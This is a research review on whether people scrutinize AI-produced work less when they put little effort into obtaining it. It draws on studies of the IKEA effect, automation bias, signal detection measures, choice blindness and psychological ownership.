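# Do people scrutinize AI-produced work less when they invested no effort in it?

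## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence?

People increasingly approve AI-produced work that took them little effort to obtain. Programmers merge code they did not write, and AI companies may come to rely on AI-written safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Whether anyone catches the mistakes in such work depends on scrutiny, meaning checking that could reveal a mistake. Invested effort is the work a person put into producing something, not the work of checking it. The claim is that low invested effort leads to weak scrutiny.

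A programmer spends a day writing a function that adds up payments in several currencies. A colleague types two sentences into an AI system and gets a similar function in a minute. Both functions have the same bug. They round each payment before adding, when they should round only the total. Each programmer reads their code through once before submitting it. Which of them is more likely to miss the bug?

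Psychology gives reasons to expect that either the person who spent a day on the function or the colleague who didn't would miss the bug. People tend to value what they have worked hard on, so the author has a reason not to find the function broken and would review it more leniently than the colleague, who has nothing to defend. But people also remember material they produced better than material they only read, so the author would know why each line is there, and may also feel responsible for the function. This would make the colleague more likely to miss the bug. Both kinds of effect could operate in the same person at once, so a researcher needs a way to tell them apart and to measure which is larger.

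### Three comparisons

Besides effort, the two programmers differ in whether they wrote the code, whether it came from a person or a machine, and whether they have had a day to think about currencies. An experiment that compares people's own work with AI work has all of these differences, and any of them could explain the result.

A better design keeps the AI as the producer throughout and varies how much work people do to get the output. Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, did this with 29 participants, who wrote prompts for an AI to turn into short stories. In one version of the interface, anyone who submitted a short prompt had to hold down the button for up to a minute. In another, they had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Writing a 150-word prompt removed these requirements. Participants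 wrote longer prompts under both versions than under an ordinary interface, and felt more strongly that the story was theirs. But they did not have to look for mistakes in the stories, so the experiment did not measure scrutiny.

Researchers also compare AI work with another person's work, often by changing only the label. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated the logical accuracy of online comments that contained fallacies. Among those who correctly remembered the stated source, the average rating was 3.35 for comments labeled as human-written and 2.48 for comments labeled as AI-written. The label had a large effect, but participants had produced none of the comments under either label. Only a comparison between AI work that took its requester much effort and AI work that took little isolates the effect of invested effort.

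### Requesters, reviewers and automation bias

The requester is the person who asked an AI for the work and may submit it under their own name. A reviewer checks work that they neither wrote nor requested. In many software teams, a bug gets through only if both miss it.

The distinction matters because a reviewer has put no effort into producing the code, whether a person or a machine wrote it. An experiment on reviewers can show how people treat machine-made code, but not what happens when someone who would once have written the code asks for it instead. Requesters know what they wanted, often better than any reviewer does, but they may find the result harder to follow because they did not write it, as Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, the plan for an interview study. They add that developers tend to avoid the work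 of understanding code when finishing the task is the priority.

Both requesters and reviewers can show automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet* takes its formal definition from earlier work by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it against other information, or in spite of that information. A programmer who ships a bug because an AI code checker did not flag it has made an omission error, and one who accepts a faulty AI-written function has made something close to a commission error.

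In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students tracked a target and watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, half of them with an aid that announced events. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found a similar pattern in medicine, where correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by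 86.6%.

Nobody in the cockpit experiment had made anything, so automation bias can be strong even when invested effort does not vary. A finding that people accept faulty AI output therefore does not by itself support the claim about effort.

### Measuring scrutiny

The most direct way to measure scrutiny is to plant known mistakes and count how many the checker reports. False objections must be counted too, because a checker who rejects everything finds every mistake. Time spent, tests run and eye movements measure how hard somebody checked. These measures are appealing in real workplaces, where no one knows how many bugs there were to find, but they don't always match the number of errors found.

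Time spent checking can be a misleading measure of scrutiny. In an experiment reported in *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day working week and then judged eight AI-written passages based on the same sources, four sound and four flawed. Some participants had a chatbot that would draft text from the start. Others could get drafted text only after their own essay contained a position and a supporting argument. This second group spent about five minutes longer on the essay and reported more effort. They then finished the checking in 17.4 minutes on average, compared with 22.2 for the group with the unrestricted chatbot. If time were the measure of scrutiny, early effort would appear to have made people about a fifth less careful. Yet the published percentages imply that both groups detected about 49% of the flawed passages. Su and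 colleagues suggest that the early work gave people an understanding of the material that the others had to build while checking.

That experiment comes close to testing the effect of invested effort, but the participants checked new passages rather than the essays they had written with the AI's help. The results therefore bear more on effort spent learning a topic than on effort spent producing the work being checked.

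Longer gaze, like more time spent, does not necessarily mean closer checking. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 software practitioners human-written code and told them that an AI had generated parts of it. The practitioners looked longer at the parts labeled as AI-generated, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex. The researchers had planted faults but did not score whether anyone found them, so the extra looking could have been closer checking or puzzlement. Gaze still has some value as a proxy, since the paper cites an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. But people can look directly at something without noticing it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 20 of 24 experienced radiologists did not report a picture of a gorilla inserted into a lung scan,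 although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

Self-report is the easiest measure to collect, but also the weakest. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) briefly showed people an unexpected red line and asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Of those who answered no, 63.6% correctly reported which side the line had been on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Whether people say they noticed something depends partly on how sure they want to be before saying yes, just as whether a checker objects depends partly on how sure they want to be before objecting.

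### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates a checker's sensitivity, which is how well they tell faulty work from sound work, from their threshold, which is how much doubt they need before objecting. In this model, each piece of work leaves the checker with some amount of doubt. Faulty work raises more doubt on average than sound work, but the two ranges overlap. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory as a framework for people who oversee AI outputs.

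Let H be the share of faulty items that the checker flags and F the share of sound items that the checker flags. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A larger d′ means better discrimination. The value of c is zero when the threshold is midway between the averages for faulty and sound work, and positive when the checker requires more doubt than that. Nartker and colleagues use these formulas for human observers, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies them to language models. The formulas assume that doubt follows a normal distribution with the same spread for faulty and sound items.

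A hypothetical checker, Ana, flags 80% of faulty functions and 10% of sound ones, so her d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.12 and her c is −½(0.84 − 1.28) ≈ 0.22. A second checker, Ben, flags 60% of faulty functions and 3% of sound ones.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged (H) | 80% | 60% |
| Sound items flagged (F) | 10% | 3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.22 | 0.81 |
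| Correct judgments, if half the items are faulty | 85% | 78.5% |

Ben misses twice as many faulty functions as Ana, and his overall accuracy is lower. He can tell faulty functions from sound ones as well as she can, but he objects less readily. Training him to recognise bugs would be the wrong remedy if he needs a reason to speak up sooner.

The two numbers also help distinguish the rival predictions about effort. If working on something makes people lenient, the plainest sign would be a higher c with d′ unchanged, because the author would have the same doubts as anyone else but dismiss them. If it gives them useful knowledge, d′ should rise. This test is imperfect because a lenient author may also stop reading early and never form the doubt, which would lower d′.

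These measures can't be calculated unless the test includes sound items as well as flawed ones. Nartker and colleagues included trials with no unexpected object, and in one experiment about 7% of people reported noticing something in those trials. When there was an object, 71% reported it. Together, these rates gave a c of 0.45, a clear tendency to deny noticing. Having too few items per person is also a problem. With four flawed passages each, as in the experiment by Su and colleagues, someone who catches all four has an H of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. Nartker and colleagues dealt with this by pooling many people's answers and adding half a response to every cell of the count.

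### What an experiment must hold fixed

A study first needs to control for the quality of the work. Määttä and colleagues note that AI-written code can contain bugs that are hidden or different from those people write. If the AI's bugs are subtler, people will miss more of them even if they check just as hard. Giving everyone the same code with the same planted mistakes removes this difference.

Error prevalence, the share of checked items that contain a mistake, also has to match. When 50 of 100 functions are faulty, Ana raises 40 justified objections and 5 false ones. If only 2 of 100 were faulty, with the same sensitivity and threshold she could expect between one and two justified objections and about ten false ones. Most of her objections would then be mistaken, and a manager might well call her careless or obstructive. In practice, she may also change how she checks once faults become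 rare.

The source label must be the same for both groups, given how much a label alone moved the ratings in *Label Over Logic?*. Checking the work must also take the same effort in both groups. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI-suggested annotations and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. This result is about the effort of checking, but it is easy to mistake for one about the effort of producing the work, particularly since long AI outputs are quick to obtain and slow to read.

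The checker's knowledge is hard to handle because it is both a confound and one of the ways effort might help. In a cleaner version of the two-programmer example, everyone asks an AI for the same function, and a coin toss decides who receives it after writing one sentence and who must first spend an hour working out the specification. Everyone then checks identical code with the same label, tests and deadline. If the hour-long group finds more bugs, they may care more, or they may just have learned how rounding ought to work. Researchers could isolate the effect of having laboured by using an uninformative task, like Joshi and Vogel's slider, which teaches a person nothing about the story. But if they want to predict what happens in a software team, they should leave the knowledge in, because there people learn as they put in the effort.

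## Does working on something make people judge it more leniently?

People tend to value things more when they have made them themselves. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) called this the IKEA effect, after the company whose customers assemble their own furniture. If people also overlook faults in what they make, they should judge it more leniently than work they got from an AI in a minute.

### The IKEA effect

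In the first of four experiments by Norton and colleagues, 52 people at an American university either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected a ready-made one, then bid their own money for it. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. This rule gives people no reason to bid more or less than the box is worth to them. The builders could not customize the box, so they could not have preferred theirs because it suited their taste.

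In the origami experiment, people folded a paper crane or frog and bid on it. A second group bid on the same pieces, and a third group bid on pieces by experienced folders. In the Lego experiment, participants worked in pairs and bid on their own small set and their partner's. Some received the set ready-built, some built it, and some built it and then took it apart. The last experiment used storage boxes again, but some builders had to stop two steps before the end.

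| Task | Average bid for own finished work | Average bids for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Storage box | $0.78 | $0.48 for a ready-made box |
| Origami | $0.23 | $0.05 from other people for the same pieces; $0.27 for experts' pieces |
| Lego | $0.84 | $0.42 for the partner's set; $0.43 for one's own set after taking it apart |
| Storage box, last experiment | $1.46 | $0.59 for a box two steps short of complete |

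Time spent handling the object does not explain these bids. People who built their Lego set and took it apart spent longer with it than people who only built it, yet they bid about half as much, even though they could have rebuilt the 10 to 12 pieces in moments. Being assigned a set did not significantly raise bids either. People with ready-built sets bid $0.32 for their own and $0.26 for their partner's. Norton and colleagues conclude that effort makes people value an object more only when the effort succeeds. If leniency follows the same pattern, programmers should judge a finished function they worked on more leniently than a half-written one, and they usually submit finished functions for review.

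Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, repeated the test with 103 German students and bracelets made of small rubber bands. Barth's (2019) doctoral dissertation gives the full results. Students who made a bracelet bid €1.65 on average, while those who only chose a ready-made one and wrote about it bid €0.29. Psychological ownership, the feeling that the bracelet was "mine", explained part of the increase. Three more groups made bracelets after hearing that a company might produce the best designs. Those who finished bid €2.06, those who then had to take the bracelet apart bid €0.66, and those whom an assistant interrupted halfway bid €1.53. The difference between finishing and being interrupted was not statistically significant, but with about 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

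Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, combined 45 studies and found that people who had helped make or design a product valued it 0.57 standard deviations more than people who had not. If valuations follow a normal curve, the average maker values the product more than about 72% of non-makers do. The size of the effect varied widely between studies. Most of the products were physical objects such as mugs and T-shirts, but some were music playlists, presentations and a mobile app, which are more like what people now request from AI.

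### Effort justification and the effort heuristic

Norton and colleagues explain the IKEA effect partly by effort justification, the tendency to value an outcome more because one worked for it. The idea comes from cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict. Someone who has worked hard for a poor result can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the result is good. In a 1959 experiment by Aronson and Mills, which Pelled describes, women went through initiations of varying severity before joining a discussion group. They all attended the same dull discussion, and those who had a more severe initiation rated the group more highly.

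If effort justification produces the IKEA effect, people who work harder on something should value it more. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood tested this in *When and how does labour lead to love?* with 128 children aged five and six. Each child attached either ten pieces to a bare foam monster or five to a half-finished one, then divided gold coins between toys to show what they were worth. The children valued their own monster more than an identical one, but those who attached ten pieces valued theirs no more than those who attached five. In another experiment, 64 children still preferred their own monster when they knew it would stay on the museum wall. Marsh and colleagues suggest that a creation becomes part of how children see themselves. They also note that the task was fun, so ten pieces may not have felt like more work than five.

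The claim about AI concerns how much effort people put in. If people instead respond to having made something at all, someone who contributes a few sentences and one correction may value the result as much as someone who spent an afternoon on it.

Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails*, discusses a failed attempt to replicate one of dissonance theory's major experimental paradigms. Experts had vetted the design in advance, but Sleegers argues that a failure in one paradigm does not refute the theory. The IKEA effect could be real even if the theory is wrong, since people could overvalue their own work for some other reason.

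The effort heuristic is a different idea, which Pelled traces to Kruger and colleagues (2004). The Decision Lab's *Why do we place disproportionately high value on things we helped to create?* describes it as judging a product by the effort that went into it, even when someone else did the work. A shopper who pays extra for a bowl because it is "handmade" is using the effort heuristic, but didn't make the bowl and so has no effort of their own to justify.

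Effort justification and the effort heuristic both imply less favorable judgments of effortless AI output, but for different reasons. Under effort justification, a requester who spent an afternoon rewriting prompts should be more lenient than one who typed two sentences and has almost no effort to justify. Reviewers have put in no effort in either case, so effort justification gives them no reason to be lenient. Under the effort heuristic, people judge a function by how much work they believe went into it. Requesters and reviewers should both think less of it if they believe the AI produced it without effort, and more of it if they learn that the AI ran for six hours. A researcher could separate the two ideas by giving reviewers identical code with different accounts of how long it took, because effort justification could not explain a difference in their ratings.

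Even then, a lower rating would not necessarily mean closer checking, because a reviewer who expects poor work might read every line or reject the function without reading it.

### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

None of these experiments asked anyone to find a mistake. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) came closer by having people judge arguments they did not realise they had written. The method relies on choice blindness, the failure to notice that a recorded choice is not the one you made. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes the classic demonstration, in which experimenters secretly swapped the face a participant had chosen for one they had turned down. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and explained choices they had never made.

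In the first experiment by Trouche and colleagues, 237 people solved five short logic problems online. For each problem they picked one of five answers and wrote down why. They then saw each problem again with a reminder of their own answer, along with a different answer and explanation supposedly from another participant. They could change their answer.

For four of the problems, the reminder of the participant's answer was accurate, and the researchers had written the explanation attributed to the other participant. For the remaining problem, the reminder was false. People who had answered wrongly read that they had given the right answer, and people who had answered correctly read that they had given the most common wrong one. Their real answer and explanation appeared as the other participant's.

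Afterwards the researchers described the switch and asked who had noticed it. Among the 108 people in the analysis who had not, 56% rejected their own argument and stayed with the answer falsely attributed to them. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers. In a second experiment with 174 people, 58% of those who did not notice the switch rejected their own argument (69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones). Trouche and colleagues call this pattern selective laziness, because people reason carelessly when they produce arguments and more carefully when they evaluate other people's.

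The second experiment also recorded what people did while writing. They first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their mind. Counting each abandoned or rejected answer as an objection gives the following values of d′ and c for the 86 people who did not notice the switch.

| | While writing the argument | When they thought it was someone else's |
|---|---|---|
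| Wrong answers rejected (H) | 20% | 69% |
| Right answers rejected (F) | 24% | 43% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.13 | 0.68 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.78 | −0.17 |

While writing, people could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones. If they had formed doubts and dismissed them, response bias (c) would have been high, but sensitivity (d′) would have been well above zero. Judging by the figures, they more likely never formed the doubts.

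Some of the difference between the columns may come from reluctance to change an answer. People who kept their answer during the writing stage were accepting their own argument, but after the switch, people who kept the answer recorded as theirs were rejecting that argument. Reluctance alone would therefore lower c but not raise d′. However, people who had been wrong now saw the right answer labeled as their own, and they could have raised d′ by recognising it without studying the argument closely.

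The switch also changed two things at once, since participants believed both that someone else had written the argument and that its conclusion contradicted their own. Trouche and colleagues attribute the extra care to the disagreement. They cite earlier research in which people were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they agreed with the conclusion, and they expect this to hold regardless of who wrote the argument.

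On that account, people will not always be stricter with AI work than with their own. Suppose an analyst believes that a price rise caused a fall in sales, asks an AI to make that case, and gets three fluent pages. The analyst has put in almost no effort but agrees with every conclusion, so they would probably check the pages about as superficially as they would their own argument. They would probably check more closely if the AI contradicted them.

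### Who noticed the switch

The rejection rates exclude participants who said they had noticed the switch, who made up 53% of the sample in the first experiment and 46% in the second. In the first experiment, 64% of people who had answered correctly noticed, compared with 41% of people who had answered wrongly. The people left in the analysis had therefore been wrong more often, and they had probably thought less about their arguments or remembered them less well. Such people may be unusually ready to reject what they wrote. If everyone who noticed would otherwise have accepted their own argument, the rejection rate in the first experiment would have been about 26%.

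That is the worst case, since many people who said they had noticed may not have. Only 32% of them could identify the problem the researchers had altered. The second experiment confirms the first, but the same team ran it with the same kind of problem and excluded a similar share of participants. No other team appears to have published a replication.

Wu tested whether people who compare AI answers show choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters pick the better of two AI answers, and developers use those choices to train a model to produce answers that people prefer. Wu had 50 online workers each rate 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. The raters objected in 18 of 200 cases, or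 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

In 42 cases, raters drew on the swapped-in answer in their justification. One rater had chosen a reply explaining that Lucifer is called the "morning star" because of the planet Venus. The swapped-in reply wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate". In another 69 cases, the justification matched the answer the rater had originally chosen, so the rater remembered something of the choice but did not object to the swap. Wu used language models to sort the justifications and then checked the results by hand.

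The gap between the 9% and the roughly half of participants who noticed in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues is weak evidence that people recognise a swap more easily when they wrote the material themselves. Wu counted objections made on the spot, while Trouche and colleagues described the switch first and then asked about it. Another nine of Wu's raters described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, which brings the share who showed some awareness to 40%, not far below the 46% and 53% in the earlier experiments.

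Wu's raters only read the answers and chose one. Some still defended text they had just rejected, because the page presented it as their choice. This suggests that people can become lenient toward AI output just by regarding it as theirs, even if they did no work on it.

### From valuing work to overlooking its faults

People can be fond of a bookshelf they built and still know that it wobbles. They may even check it more often than one they bought, because they want it to last. Similarly, a bid of 23 cents for a paper crane shows how much the person who folded it values it, but not how many crooked folds they can see. The bidding experiments therefore don't measure people's sensitivity to flaws (d′) or their threshold for reporting them (c).

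One small result suggests that working on something affects judgment as well as attachment. Norton and colleagues had 14 more students fold cranes, bid for them, and guess what the average student would bid. The students bid $0.19 and guessed $0.21, but outsiders in the main origami experiment had bid only $0.05. The folders therefore seem to have misjudged how their work looked to other people. But no one asked them to point out flaws, and they may have seen every flaw and wrongly assumed others would not mind.

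The other weak step in the inference is the assumption that requesters see AI output as somebody else's work. Fink and Geldman report in *The effects of consumer participation in product construction and design on willingness to pay* that earlier studies found designing a product raises its value to the designer more than assembling it does, because only designing involves choice. A requester who writes a detailed specification does the designing and leaves the assembly to the AI, so they could value the resulting code as their own.

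Pelled describes 3D printing experiments by Wiecek and colleagues in which participants did little to produce the printed items, much like someone who types a two-sentence prompt and waits. Taking part still made people value products meant for pleasure more highly, but it had no such effect for practical products. Most code is practical, so a requester might feel little attachment to a function that came from one short prompt, and much more to one that followed a page of their own decisions about currencies and rounding.

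## Do people feel less ownership of AI-produced work, and less responsibility for it?

Effort may make people lenient toward their work, but a lack of effort could also make them check it less closely. People who put little work into something may not feel that it is theirs, and may then feel less responsible for it. Experiments offer better evidence for this loss of ownership and responsibility than for the reduced checking that might follow.

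### Where the feeling of ownership comes from

People can feel that a desk is theirs even though their employer owns it. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in *The State of Psychological Ownership* (2003), trace this feeling to the needs to have an effect on the world, to express who one is, and to have a place of one's own. In an earlier working paper, *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, they propose that people come to regard something as theirs by controlling it, getting to know it intimately, and investing themselves in it. Pierce and colleagues suggest that creating something is perhaps the most powerful way to invest oneself in it. They offered these ideas as propositions for others to test.

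Delegating work to an AI can weaken all three sources of ownership. A programmer who gets a payment function by typing two sentences controls only the request, first sees the code when it is finished, and has put little thought into it. In *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*, students who outsourced their work to AI said they had less control over the reasoning, knew the content less well and put less of themselves into the result. Students who set the goals, evaluated the AI's output and revised it in their own voice said the work still felt like theirs.

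### Copying from an AI and working with it

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) tested this with computer science students and included 55 of them in the analysis. The students had 30 minutes to solve three introductory C programming problems. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others could use Google with its AI features turned off.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
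|---|---|---|
| Score on the problems | 89% | 69% |
| Average time spent | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Could accurately recall a line of their code | 48% | 85% |
| Ownership questionnaire (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 4.30 |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The students with ChatGPT submitted better code but felt much less ownership of it. They also spent less time on it and remembered less of it, which fits the theory, but the experiment can't show which of these differences lowered ownership.

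The averages also combine two ways of using ChatGPT. Of the 29 students who had it, 15 pasted in the task and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar do not report ownership separately for the two groups.

Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment by Yin, Lee, Jia and Wakslak. About 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did a writing task typical of their jobs. The researchers assigned some to write without AI, some to work on their own ideas with an AI, and some to copy and paste its answer. Those who copied felt nearly 20% less ownership than those who wrote without AI. Those who worked on their own ideas with the AI felt about as much ownership as those who wrote without it.

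Despite their low sense of ownership, people who copied also reported more enjoyment and more satisfaction with the result, by up to 29%. Effort justification predicts the opposite, since they had done the least work, but the AI's text may have been better than what they would have written. A requester who likes a text but doesn't feel that it is theirs has little reason to look for mistakes.

### Longer prompts and the limits of effort

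Copying and writing alone differ in who does the writing as well as in how much effort people put in. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) instead varied the length of the prompt. Participants produced short stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. In most conditions they wrote a prompt of a required length and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the story, but in one condition they wrote the story themselves. They then rated their ownership of the story from 1 to 7. The first experiment had 31 participants and the second had 34.

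| How the story was written | Ownership, first experiment | Ownership, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| By AI from a minimum of 3 words | 1.80 | not tested |
| By AI from 50–100 words | 3.90 | not tested |
| By AI from 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| By AI from 175–200 words | not tested | 4.70 |
| By AI from 200–250 words | not tested | 4.54 |
| By the participant alone | 6.29 | 6.19 |

People's sense of ownership rose steeply at first as their prompts got longer, then levelled off. Even people who wrote a prompt longer than the finished story felt less ownership than when they wrote the story themselves.

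Less effort does not seem to explain all of that remaining gap. In the first experiment, participants spent 8.4 minutes on the 150-word prompt and 9.5 minutes on their own story, and rated the two tasks about equally mentally demanding (3.90 and 4.10 out of 7). Yet they felt 1.7 points less ownership of the AI's version. Their lack of control over the final wording is a plausible explanation. If so, someone who works hard on instructions for an AI may still feel less ownership than someone who works equally hard writing the text themselves.

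Joshi and Vogel's 2025 experiments, which made short prompts tedious to submit, suggest that the thought and effort behind a longer prompt may matter more to ownership than its length. Median ownership rose from 28 out of 100 with an ordinary interface to 41 when people had to hold down a button and 47.5 when they had to move a slider. Participants always used the ordinary interface first, so some of the increase may have come from familiarity with the task. Across the conditions, ownership correlated more strongly with mental demand (0.50) and effort (0.42) than with the number of words (0.28).

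In a second experiment, with 30 new participants, an AI also suggested details to add to the prompt. Median prompt length rose to about 150 words with both the button and the slider, from 35 and 49 words in the first experiment, but feelings of ownership did not rise significantly. Adding words may not help much unless people also think harder about what they want. However, the link between thinking harder and ownership is a correlation, and people who like their story idea may think harder about it and also feel more ownership of the story.

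Stories are also more personal than most work people approve in an office. Bergh and Vassar cite a study by Wasi and colleagues in which people felt more ownership of technical AI-written content, such as emails, than of creative content, such as poems. The effects found with short stories may therefore differ in size when the work is a function that adds up payments.

### Signing work that does not feel like one's own

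People may put their name to AI-written text without feeling that it is theirs, which Draxler and colleagues (2024) called the AI ghostwriter effect. As Joshi and Vogel describe the experiment, participants either wrote a postcard themselves or chose or edited one that an AI had written, and then "signed" it. Those who used the AI's text did not feel ownership of it, but they did not list the AI as an author either. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) adds that in this research, having more influence over the text increased people's sense of ownership, but personalizing the text alone did not. An AI that imitates someone's writing style may therefore not make them feel that the text is theirs.

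The programming students were more willing to credit the AI. Only two of the 29 who had ChatGPT claimed sole authorship, and 11 said they would name it as co-author or main author. But Bergh and Vassar asked them directly how they would divide the credit, and programmers submitting code at work may never be asked. A reviewer who sees a colleague's name on code therefore can't be sure that the colleague considers it their own work.

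*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that did not. One respondent wrote about a task that did not, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Another did not understand or feel responsible for an AI-written codebase, and expected to be annoyed at having to fix it later. Only 52 people completed the survey, and many used AI heavily and came from the researchers' own networks. Their answers show how some people experience low ownership, but not how common it is.

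Survey respondents were also less sure they could have done the task without AI when it felt like their own. For that task, 42% answered "definitely yes", compared with 63% for the one that did not feel like their own. Two respondents used AI to illustrate books because they could not draw. People like them may care a lot about the result but lack the skill to spot its flaws.

### Does lower ownership reduce felt responsibility?

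In *Delegated Minds*, Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026) had 138 people do a writing task either by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. Those who used the assistant felt less ownership of the text and less responsibility for it. They also felt less in control of the text, less familiar with it and less personally invested in it, and felt less strongly that it matched how they saw themselves. The researchers found that ownership "fully mediates" the effect of AI use on responsibility.

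Mediation analysis asks how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Let A be 1 for people who used the AI and 0 for everyone else, O their ownership score and R their responsibility score. A simple version fits two equations:

O = i₁ + aA

R = i₂ + c′A + bO

The constants i₁ and i₂ set the starting levels. The total effect is the sum of the indirect effect, a × b, which passes through ownership, and the direct effect, c′. Suppose AI use lowers ownership by 2 points, and each point of ownership goes with half a point of responsibility. The indirect effect is then −1. If AI users feel 1 point less responsible in total, c′ is zero and mediation is full. People with the same ownership score then feel equally responsible on average, whether or not they used AI.

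A result like this does not prove that lower ownership causes lower responsibility. Researchers who randomly assign people to use AI can conclude that AI use reduced both feelings, but they don't randomly assign how much ownership each person feels. Using AI might make people less engaged in the task, and low engagement might reduce both feelings. If the ownership score tracks engagement closely, the analysis can then show full mediation even though ownership has no effect on responsibility. In that case, making people feel more ownership, perhaps by printing their name above the text, would not make them feel more responsible.

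Feeling responsible for work could also lead people to feel that it is theirs. Pierce and colleagues propose that people who feel responsible for something begin to invest themselves in it and so come to see it as their own, as a mentor does with a protégé. If so, a manager might do better to make the requester's responsibility clear than to try to make them feel ownership.

The two feelings may also be hard to measure separately. Joshi and Vogel calculated ownership by averaging answers to four questions, one of them about responsibility. In their first experiment the answers were so consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum) that participants may hardly have distinguished between the questions. If people treat "this is mine" and "I am responsible for this" as nearly the same statement, one will predict the other well without causing it. A sample of 138 people may also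 be too small to reveal a modest direct effect of AI use, which would make partial mediation look like full mediation.

### Does feeling responsible lead to closer checking?

Ownership seems related to what people do later. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of personal goals that an AI had written for them, and those who felt more ownership at the start were more likely to act on their goals. But acting on a goal is different from looking for mistakes in it.

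*When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) tested in a larger experiment whether people contribute less when they believe an AI did the creative work. The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. All participants rated the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. The researchers randomly attributed the slogans either to a marketing professional or to AI marketing software. Participants could then suggest a slogan of their own.

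About 26% of participants suggested a slogan. The AI label lowered the chance of suggesting one by 3.4 percentage points, about 13% of the overall rate. The paper attributes the effect mainly to the Dutch sample, but the researchers' Brookings summary, *When people think AI did the creative work*, describes similar effects in both countries.

This experiment measured willingness to contribute, not scrutiny. Someone who suggested nothing may still have read the three slogans closely, and participants who thought an AI had written them rated them as less creative and less persuasive. No participant had requested or produced the slogans, so differences in invested effort can't explain the result.

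Nikolova and colleagues also describe an experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025) with a result in the opposite direction. People read a short story labeled as written by either a human or ChatGPT, and some then did a one-minute transcription task. Those who saw the AI label transcribed about 19% more words. The two results may not conflict, because copying text and inventing a slogan are very different tasks. Together, though, they give no clear basis for predicting how hard people will work at checking.

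Checking AI output may also make people feel more ownership of it. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) reports a survey of 1,923 people in the United States and Canada, in which those who challenged the AI's output or added their own research said they kept a greater sense of ownership. Someone who tests a function and corrects its rounding gains knowledge of it and control over it, which should, according to the theory, make it feel more like theirs. Conscientious people may also be more likely both to check and to feel ownership.

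None of these studies reports how many planted mistakes people found, and published experiments that measure both ownership of AI-produced work and how many errors people catch in it are hard to find. It is also unclear whether ownership would lead people to catch more errors or fewer. Psychological ownership helped explain why students in the IKEA-effect experiments bid more for bracelets they had made, so it could make people more lenient toward work they requested. It could also make them read every line because a bug would embarrass them. If they read more closely but object less readily, the number of bugs they catch might hardly change.

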